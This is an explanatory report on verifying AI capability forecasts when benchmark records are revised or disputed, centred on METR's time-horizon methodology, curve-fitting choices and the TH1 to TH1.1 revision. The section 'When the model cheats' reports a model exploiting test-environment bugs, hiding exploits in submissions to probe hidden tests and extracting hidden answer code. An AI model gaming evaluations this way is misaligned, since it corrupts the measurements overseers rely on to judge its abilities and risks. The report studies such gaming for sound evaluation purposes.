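# Checking AI capability forecasts when the benchmark and incident records are disputed

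## What it takes to check a forecast of AI capability

A forecast of AI capability is a claim about what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, such as the score the best model will reach on a particular mathematics test by the end of next year. Some forecasters ask experts for probabilities, while others extrapolate from past test scores or from growth in the computing power that developers use for training. Many of the dates have passed, but the forecasts are hard to check because people disagree about what happened. Testers correct their tests after publishing scores, a company and an outside evaluator get different results from the same model, and some results never become public.

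### The parts of a check

AI Digest, which publishes an AI newsletter, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI later analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One question was about FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score was 2% when the survey began and 24% after OpenAI announced its o3 model. The median forecast for the end of the year was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%.

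Judging a forecast takes more than those two numbers. The *forecast target* is the exact quantity or event being forecast, here the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025. "AI will be very good at maths" is not a target, because nobody could say when it had failed. A forecast also needs a stated uncertainty, and respondents could add a range that they thought 80% likely to contain the answer. The *record* is the set of published measurements or incident entries that the checker compares with the forecast. A named judge must then make the *resolution*, which is a decision on what the outcome was, following a stated rule. Finally, the checker needs a score for the forecast and a standard to compare the score with.

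Records change, so a check also has to specify a *vintage*, the version of the record that stood on a given date. For example, the median forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, was 60%. Epoch AI first gave the outcome as 66.3% and later edited it to 72.6%, though the appendix to the same analysis still has the old number. This edit doubled the forecasters' error from 6.3 percentage points to 12.6.

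Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, treats this as normal for the field. He argues that a score applies to a specific combination of model, benchmark and version, prompting, computing budget, judge and date. If a forecast's target doesn't specify one of these, people can dispute the result afterwards.

### What the numbers measure

Most forecast targets fall into a few categories. A *benchmark* is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models on the same test. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, consists of 500 small programming problems from real software projects. Once models score near the top of a benchmark, researchers can no longer use it to distinguish between them.

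The *harness* is the software, prompts, tools and limits under which a model takes the test. Changing the harness can change the result even when the model stays the same. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran o3 on the same tasks in two harnesses and estimated the model's ability at 94 minutes in one and 78 minutes in the other. The difference in the underlying task scores was statistically significant.

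A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model should complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR estimates it from a curve fitted to the model's successes and failures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works alone. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

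A *capability index* combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, so that models can be compared even if they were never run on the same benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues built one from 179 models and 38 benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and the Epoch Capabilities Index uses their approach. They acknowledge that a single number cannot really capture what a model can do, but use one for simplicity.

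### Fitting the past and predicting the future

Fitting past data closely is much easier than forecasting well. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) predicts how many AI models will exceed given amounts of training computation, and it tests its forecasting model by running it backwards over 2020 to 2023. The 90% intervals contain every observed count, which the paper calls considerable evidence for its forecasts. But those counts were public before the forecasting model existed. Its median exactly equals the count in four of the eight cases where the count was above zero, and people who build a model with the counts already available can expect some agreement of this kind.

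An *out-of-sample result* is one that played no part in making or fitting the forecast. The cleanest way to get one is to publish the forecast and wait. A quicker substitute is the backtest, in which the method is fitted only to older data and then used to predict newer data. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) split its models into four successive groups and predicted each group after the first using all the earlier ones. The best method it tried had a typical error of about 8 percentage points on leading models. That figure probably understates the method's error a little, because the method was chosen after all the errors were known.

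Knowledge of the outcome can also leak into a forecast. If the forecaster is an AI system, its training data or search results may contain the answer. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an apparently record-breaking performance as "a mirage" caused by such leakage and reports that problem queries affected 57% of the benchmark.

Even a real out-of-sample hit does not by itself demonstrate skill. Nearly every AI measure has been rising, so a forecaster who predicts "much higher than today" will be right most of the time. The check therefore needs a *baseline*, a prediction from a simple rule that takes no insight. The usual rule is that the old trend continues. Ho and colleagues give an example, which they call naive. Their index of leading models had been rising by 0.55 units a year. Extending that trend to October 2028 and converting the result into METR's terms gives a time horizon of 17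 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Someone who forecasts 17 weeks for that date and turns out to be right has done no better than the baseline.

A forecaster outperforms simple trend extrapolation mostly by anticipating changes in the trend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. In a year when the trend continues, an informed forecaster and a simple extrapolation will therefore score about the same, and a check on that year alone can hardly distinguish them.

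### Three simple measures

For quantities that grow by multiplication, the natural measure of forecast error is the ratio of outcome to forecast. The median respondent in AI Digest's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times the forecast.

Whether the forecasters beat the trend depends on the starting revenue figure. Many respondents reasoned from growth of two to three times a year. The survey gave them $4.7 billion as the current revenue, and tripling that gives $14.1 billion, which was less accurate than the median forecast. But the $4.7 billion was out of date, because it relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024. With hindsight, Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion, and tripling that gives $19.2 billion, which was more accurate than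 the median forecast. The first baseline is fairer because it uses the figure the forecasters were given.

The standard measure for forecasts of yes/no events is the *Brier score*, (p − outcome)², where p is the forecast probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its own models pose in four areas.

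| Risk area | Median forecast of a rise | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Rose | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 30% | Rose | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | Rose | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | 40% | No resolution | none |

The average of the three scores is 0.258, slightly worse than a forecast of 50% on every question would have earned. The fourth question was not scored because OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework during the year. Had the rules treated a removed category as "did not rise", the fourth score would have been 0.16 and the average 0.233, slightly better than the 50% forecast. Four questions are far too few to judge anyone by, but the example shows that one line in the resolution rule can change whether a forecaster beats chance. OpenAI was also rating its own products, which made it an odd judge.

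Forecasters sometimes fail to beat even the 50% baseline. *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Schoenegger and Park in which GPT-4 did not significantly outperform that baseline on questions from a live forecasting tournament.

*Interval coverage* is the share of stated intervals that contain the outcome. If people judge their own uncertainty well, about 80% of their 80% intervals should contain it. In the survey, coverage was 87% for SWE-bench Verified, 76.5% for FrontierMath and only 57.7% for revenue. The average over all seven questions with intervals was about 77%. This is close to 80%, but it is weaker evidence of good calibration than 900 independent intervals would provide, because everyone who answered a question faced the same outcome. All 111 revenue intervals, for example, were tested against one result that surprised many people. The survey is therefore closer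 to seven trials than to the roughly 900 intervals it contains.

All of these measures assume the outcome is known. METR's central estimate of the time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports the confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours, so forecasts of 6 hours and 60 hours both fall within it.

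### How the record comes into dispute

Sometimes the publisher revises the estimate that a forecast is checked against. In January 2026 METR replaced its first task suite, TH1, with a larger one, TH1.1, and its time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. A forecast of 140 minutes would have been nearly perfect on TH1 but too low by a factor of 1.5 on TH1.1. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

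Sources can also conflict. OpenAI's internal tests gave o3 about 25% on FrontierMath, while the highest score in Epoch AI's tests was about 18.7%. AI Digest's respondents started from OpenAI's number, but the question was resolved using Epoch AI's. Many other quantities have only one source. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit sample, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa does not fault METR for this, but results from one set of tasks and one procedure do not confirm one another as results from separate teams would.

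A check is also unreliable if the checker picks the comparison trend after seeing the results. METR's January 2026 release gives several doubling times for the fitted trend in time horizons: 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Over one year, these multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 6.9 and 17. If horizons then grew tenfold in a year, a commentator could truthfully say that progress was faster or slower than the trend, depending on which trend they chose. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had already reported a doubling time of about six months on 2023–2025 data and about three months on 2024 models alone, and warned that no extrapolation from such data would be robust.

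For a fixed set of models, growth rates are more reliable to check forecasts against than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

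Finally, the public record is incomplete. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, because it lacks the capacity to test them all. The resolution for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, uses the results of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if they had been tested. Some gaps are deliberate. METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at nearly twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment about the pace of improvement.

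### Three verdicts

When people say that a forecast "held up", they may mean that the number was right, that the method was sound, or that people had interpreted the measured quantity correctly. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

The FrontierMath forecast of 40% was close to the outcome of 40.7%, but the method behind it looks less impressive. The median forecast was around 30% below the outcome among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3, and around 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The pooled forecast fell between the two. A sound method can also produce a wrong forecast if the trend breaks for reasons nobody could have known.

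Even when a forecast is close to the outcome, it can be unclear what the benchmark score means. The median forecast for RE-Bench was 1.1, on a scale where 1 is the level of a human expert, and the outcome was 1.13. Epoch AI does not conclude from this that AI can now do the work of AI researchers, because the benchmark's tasks are clean, with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, while real research happens in very large, messy codebases. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily verify an answer, and warns that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much.

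Critics of the METR chart mostly make this last point, though they differ on how far to take it. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, doubts that the benchmark measures anything of substance, partly because its tasks are so unlike real software work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, allows that such charts may be "narrowly correct" about benchmarks but argues that they badly overstate what AI does inside companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the critics some support. It estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of in-house research tasks of two to four hours, well short of the 12-hour horizon that METR had given Claude Opus 4.6 months earlier. But this kind of gap is evidence against reading the forecasts as predictions about real work, and the accuracy of the forecast numbers has to be checked separately. Naam himself says that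 many predictions by the forecasters he criticises were "stunningly accurate".

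## How task results become a capability figure

A time horizon is estimated from a fitted curve rather than observed directly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, contrast METR's chart with the Keeling Curve, the long-running record of atmospheric carbon dioxide. The Keeling Curve plots a physical measurement, while each point on METR's chart is a statistical estimate that others can criticise and improve. The estimate depends on a series of choices, some of which shift it enough to change the verdict on a forecast.

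### From passes and failures to a curve

The TH1.1 suite has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. Of these, 66 are tiny steps that take a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script from four file names. Another 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take a minute to 30 hours. The other five are RE-Bench problems, which METR rates at eight hours each. One task of about an hour is to work out conversion rules from examples and write a Python script that uses them to convert data from one format to another.

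METR estimates how long each task takes a human. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the task, usually with the same instructions as the AI model, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original time-horizon paper, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that using ordinary averages would raise the human times by about 25%. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR has no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead.

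The model then attempts each task several times, typically eight, and each attempt either passes or fails. If a task gives a continuous score, METR sets the pass mark at human level, which on RE-Bench is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. An attempt that scores just below the pass mark counts as a failure, the same as one that achieved nothing.

Some families contain up to 20 tasks. To keep them from dominating the result, METR weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore has four times the weight of a standalone task, instead of the 16 times it would have if all tasks were weighted equally.

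The last step is to fit a logistic curve to the weighted results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the task's human time and p is the probability that the model succeeds. METR's software looks for the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, and it does this separately for each model. The formula is easier to read as odds: p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β. When t equals h the odds are even, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any probability p:

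p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4. Suppose two models both have a 50% horizon of 720 minutes (12 hours) but different slopes.

| Slope β | Success on a 1-minute task | Success on a 4-hour task | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 98.1% | 65.9% | 71 minutes |
| 0.8 | 99.5% | 70.7% | 127 minutes |

The two models' success rates on a four-hour task differ by less than five percentage points, yet one model's 80% horizon is 1.8 times as long as the other's. The slopes are illustrative, but the lower one is close to what METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which covers earlier models, reported 50% horizons only four to six times as long as the 80% horizons.

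A forecast of the 80% horizon is therefore largely a forecast of the slope, and a poor second test of a forecaster who has already predicted the 50% horizon. Kwa points out that the curve has only two parameters, so its top and bottom cannot move independently. A model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten its curve.

The 50% is an average over tasks of about the horizon length, and the model doesn't necessarily have an even chance on each one. METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third of tasks in the range of 90 minutes to three hours, which includes its TH1 horizon. It always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern across the whole dataset. When one model attempted the same task repeatedly, 83% of the sets of attempts were all passes or all failures, compared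 with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Running a model eight times on one task therefore gives much less information than running it once on eight different tasks.

METR's confidence intervals account for this. The software resamples the task families, then the tasks within them, then the attempts, and refits the curve each time. The interval shows how much the horizon might have changed with a different sample of similar tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, the TH1 estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

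### How much the fit matters

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Later that month, Alexander Barry explained it in a research note for METR and tested how far other reasonable choices would move the results.

The mistake concerned regularization, a penalty that statisticians add to a fit to keep its parameters small. METR's software penalized large values of β, which made every curve a little too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the horizon was too high. Correcting the error lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. The penalty tended to make weak models' horizons too low, so the mistake also exaggerated the growth from weak to strong models. A 20% correction can change the result of a forecast check. If METR had published a horizon of 12.5 hours, a forecast of 10 hours would have looked 20% too low, but after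 the correction it would have been exactly right.

Barry then looked at the shape of the curve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, where the logistic curve predicts almost certain success. A failure where the curve gave a 99.9% chance of success reduces the log-likelihood ten times as much as a failure where it gave 50%. These failures therefore make the best-fitting curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

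Barry showed how strong this effect is by editing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the edited results are strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to just over two hours. Ideally, a measure of capability wouldn't fall when results improve, but Barry found a substantial drop only for Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limit of the task suite.

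Barry also tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. One gave all models the same slope, another allowed for a small failure rate even on trivial tasks, and a few assumed no particular formula. For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Most of these methods gave a lower 50% horizon than METR's standard method.

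To compare the methods out of sample, he left out one task family at a time, refitted the curve without it, and predicted the model's results on the missing family. The logistic curve with a common slope did best on both measures of error. Other figures in the note imply that this curve gives Opus 4.6 about 8 hours 20 minutes, some 30% below the published figure. Several methods, including METR's own, did nearly as well, so the test gives only a mild reason to prefer the lower number. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with their own tests, and the common slope beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures.

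The choice of tasks made a larger difference. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench problems. For most models, dropping the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by 5–10% in either direction. For Claude Opus 4.6, it reduces the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one RE-Bench problem that Opus 4.5 had always failed, and on three others the success rate rose from 25% or 50% to at least 86%.

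Training on the public tasks would explain such a jump, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks showed no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry thinks the successes are probably real, since Opus 4.6 is generally good at this kind of optimisation problem. Even so, a few tasks account for almost five hours of the published horizon.

Errors in the human times also affect the result. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest listed times tend to include those whose times are too high, just as the top exam scores include some lucky ones. A model that passes these overestimated tasks gets credit for longer work than it has done.

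Nobody can remove the noise from the data, so Barry used a method called SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). He added extra noise to the human times at several levels, fitted the horizon on 200 simulated datasets at each level, and measured how the horizon rose with the noise. He then extended that relationship backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise. For Opus 4.6, the horizon from the standard curve fell to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is shaky because it extrapolates into a region with no data. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled. A cruder check, capping every task at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10–15%.

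| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 h 59 min |
| Common slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Standard fit, corrected for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Standard fit, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |

All of these figures lie within METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours, which gives Barry some reassurance. But the alternatives are all lower than the published number, and most lie near the bottom of the interval. A forecast of 6 hours would have been wrong by a factor of two on the first row and by about an eighth on the last. Since all five rows use the same model's attempts, more attempts wouldn't settle which figure is right.

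### The choice of tasks

Barry concludes that the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than any of these decisions about the fit. Only about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to more than 20 hours, and they differ in topic and in how messy they are. If cybersecurity puzzles are common at a certain length, a model's skill at cybersecurity will influence the horizon there. METR's intervals reflect this uncertainty, often spanning a factor of two in each direction.

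However, the intervals only cover variation from drawing new tasks of the same sort. Kwa reports that when METR applied the method to other kinds of tasks, horizons were fairly similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use, partly because the models have poor visual perception. He also notes that METR mostly builds tasks that models cannot yet do but might manage in a year or two, which could bias the selection even though METR tries to be fair to both humans and models.

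An unusually easy set of tasks raises the horizons of all models together, which helps explain why growth rates are more reliable than the horizons themselves.

Barry's other main worry is that human time is a very imperfect guide to what models find difficult. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks is for AI from the pattern of successes across 26 models, then compared this with how long the task takes people. On the whole, longer tasks are harder for AI, roughly as METR's curve assumes, but difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

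Nguyen and Fithian let the curve bend to follow this flat stretch, and their version predicted unseen tasks better than the common-slope version, on average across models. The improvement came mainly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their new horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals, so those intervals don't cover the full range of results from reasonable modelling choices. For the strongest models, the bent and straight curves are almost the same.

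Their analysis also gives some support to METR's chart. It gives each AI model an ability score that is not expressed in minutes, and after rescaling, these scores are almost identical to METR's time horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's figures may therefore be a good measure of relative ability at software tasks even where the conversion into human time is wrong. This is a question of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure. An error in the conversion should have little effect on a forecast that models will improve by a certain amount, but more on a forecast that they will do "five-hour tasks".

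Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relationship stays roughly straight for tasks longer than those in the suite, where it could flatten again or become steep. METR was already close to the suite's upper limit in early 2026. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the TH1.1 suite nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

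METR's later evaluations use different kinds of task. For its test of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) used five tasks chosen to show whether the model could speed up AI research, including a version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. The suite in METR's November update includes work that requires judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Results like these may be more informative about what models can do, but they can't be converted directly into hours on the old scale.

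### Outside criticism and the replies

Critics noticed that the first suite had only 14 tasks that take a person between one and four hours. The leading models' horizons in 2025 were mostly in that range, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon noticeably. Kwa accepts most of this. METR used few tasks because it preferred quality to quantity, and he says the number was adequate at first but became a problem as models improved. One of the paper's authors, replying to another critic, said that timing people on the tasks cost more than $150,000, on top of what METR spent on task bounties and infrastructure. Kwa argues that the paper's main result was the rate of growth across horizons from seconds to hours, which does not depend on the exact horizon of any one model.

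The topics of the HCAST tasks are also public, even when the tasks are private. Most of the longer tasks in the first suite involved cybersecurity or machine learning, and a developer that wanted a better score could train its model on similar problems. A developer might also do this without aiming for a better score, since customers pay for these skills. METR found that most models' 50% horizons hardly change when the public tasks are left out, which partly addresses this concern. But that comparison can't detect training on problems that merely resemble the private tasks. Kwa concedes that developers train models extensively on tasks that a computer can mark, so it is hard to build an automatically marked test that does not overestimate performance on real work.

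*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives the most detailed criticism of the human times. It objects that METR allowed people to abandon tasks, mostly stopped them after eight hours, and averaged only the successful times. This makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose one task takes people 1 to 10 hours and another takes 1 to 100. Both would get about the same measured time, because most of the slow attempts at the second task would never finish.

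Kwa replies that METR left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. He agrees that including them would make the measured times longer. ErnestScribbler later estimated that counting the failed attempts would raise models' horizons by 28–47%, while Barry's correction for noise would lower Opus 4.6's by 25–40%. The two corrections are about the same size and point in opposite directions, so applying only one could make the figure less accurate.

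The contributor trusts the expert estimates even less. Nobody had completed the contributor's task under METR's timed conditions, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had hired. The contributor and the tester both earned more if the reported hours were higher. METR's data also listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

But when the contributor removed all the estimated tasks and repeated the analysis, the trend hardly changed, perhaps because the models of the time failed most of those tasks anyway. If so, the result is less reassuring for later models, which pass some of them. In TH1.1, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Kwa passes on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that a systematic error in the long tasks could have led METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated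 in 2025.

In another test, the contributor used only the fully private HCAST tasks and first estimated that AI would not reach month-long tasks until mid-2039, about a decade later than METR's trend suggested. METR replied that this left 32 of the 170 tasks, all too hard for any model before GPT-4. The smaller sample and shorter period made the error bars on the trend about seven times as wide. After restoring the very short tasks, which are also private, the contributor got a date of mid-2030 and corrected the post. Any dramatic result from a subset of METR's tasks therefore deserves suspicion, including results that favour METR.

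Witkin also objects that METR took the human times from a very small and biased sample of its authors' peers. The original paper used more than 800 timed attempts, but a large share were at tasks lasting seconds. METR describes the people it timed as professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of whom had attended leading universities. Kwa says that top engineers would be faster and that METR prioritized consistency.

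How long a task takes someone can depend more on familiarity with the work than on skill. When METR timed people on problems from its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The AI models' results were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a capable newcomer two hours, and forecasters who have an experienced employee in mind are predicting a different quantity.

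### When the model cheats

All of this assumes METR can tell whether an attempt succeeded. That became the main difficulty with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) began a TH1.1 evaluation of the model in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

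METR fitted the curve with three different treatments of these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Each treatment has a flaw. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate its ability. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval is so wide. The result also depends on how much of the cheating METR detects, and METR believes that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.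 METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

These differences are large enough to overwhelm most forecasts. At the 131-day doubling time METR had fitted to models released since 2023, going from 11.3 to 270 hours would take about 20 months. A forecasting question might ask whether GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon is longer than 24 hours. The answer is no under METR's usual rule and yes under either of the other rules, so the question has no clear answer unless it says how to treat cheating.

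METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge the risk from a new model, but the conclusion can't be used to test a forecast that the trend would continue, because it partly relied on that trend.

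## When the benchmark is revised after the forecast

After a forecaster commits to a number, the people who run the benchmark can still change the test. They may correct faulty questions, add harder tasks or abandon it. The checker then has a forecast about one version and results from another, so the forecast can look better or worse than it was even though no model has changed.

### METR's January 2026 revision

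The switch from TH1 to TH1.1 is unusually well documented, because METR published results from both suites side by side. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 of those it kept. Of the changed tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new estimate of how long the task takes a human, and 13 got both. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, but only 102 are unchanged. METR generally changed or removed a task because its description was confusing, its scoring had errors, or models could easily earn credit without doing the task.

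METR also replaced Vivaria, its own software for running the tests, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. This change lowered o3's horizon on the old tasks to 78 minutes. The new tasks then raised it to 119 minutes, and on those tasks the choice of software made almost no difference. METR attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

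METR's announcement compares the two suites' horizons for seven models:

| Model | TH1 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

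The revision lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as 20% faster progress. The doubling time shrank by roughly 20%, which means 26% more doublings per year.

METR notes that the new doubling time lies within the old one's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but it only just does so, and the old estimate lies outside the new interval of 107 to 161 days. METR also points out that these intervals show how far the result might move with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share many tasks. The 34-day change is therefore more notable than the intervals make it seem.

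METR says the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so show a slightly different trend. It considers the new suite an improvement that is worth "this slight change in the quantity being estimated". If someone predicted in 2025 that the doubling time would stay at 165 days, the TH1.1 figure of 131 days therefore doesn't show that they were wrong, because they were predicting a slightly different quantity.

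The doubling time since 2019 is 196 days on both suites, but the TH1.1 figure combines TH1 values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with TH1.1 values for later models. METR did not retest the three older models. Retesting them would have required significant changes to the software that lets a model use tools. When METR retested both versions of GPT-4, their estimated horizons fell by at least a third. If the three older models' horizons would have fallen too, the doubling time since 2019 on TH1.1 tasks alone would be shorter than 196 days.

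TH1 already gave a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024, or about tenfold growth a year, and the revision shortened it to 89 days. Some readers took the revision as new evidence about AI progress. *METR time horizons now 10x year* says the update "confirms" the faster trend that METR had tentatively suggested for 2024 onwards. But measured in doublings per year, about two-thirds of the gap between the 196-day figure and the 89-day figure comes from looking only at recent models, and the other third comes from METR's changes to its tests.

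The revision also qualifies the earlier finding that doubling times are robust. METR's revision shortened the post-2023 doubling time by 21%, while varying the human times in ErnestScribbler's analysis moved doubling times by less than 10%. The two results are compatible because ErnestScribbler kept the same tasks throughout. He also notes that METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, a bias he could not test. This could also change the doubling time.

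### One forecast, two verdicts

In METR's original paper, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and added that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. Suppose a forecaster ignored the caveat and extended the seven-month trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, to the release of GPT-5 on 7 August. The gap is 164 days and seven months is about 213 days, so the forecast is:

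forecast = starting horizon × 2^(164/213) = starting horizon × 1.705

The forecast is 95 minutes if it starts from the TH1 value of 56 minutes, and 102 minutes if it starts from the TH1.1 value of 60. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 was 68 to 281 minutes on TH1 and 117 to 480 minutes on TH1.1.

| Forecast from | Outcome from | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome ÷ forecast | Inside METR's interval? | Doubling time implied by the outcome |
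|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 | TH1 | 95 min | 138 min | 1.45 | Yes | 126 days |
| TH1.1 | TH1.1 | 102 min | 214 min | 2.10 | No | 89 days |
| TH1 | TH1.1 | 95 min | 214 min | 2.25 | No | 85 days |
| TH1.1 | TH1 | 102 min | 138 min | 1.35 | Yes | 136 days |

The first two rows are both consistent comparisons, but the forecast lies inside the interval in only one of them. Using a doubling time of 196 days instead of seven calendar months gives forecasts of 100 and 107 minutes and doesn't change either result.

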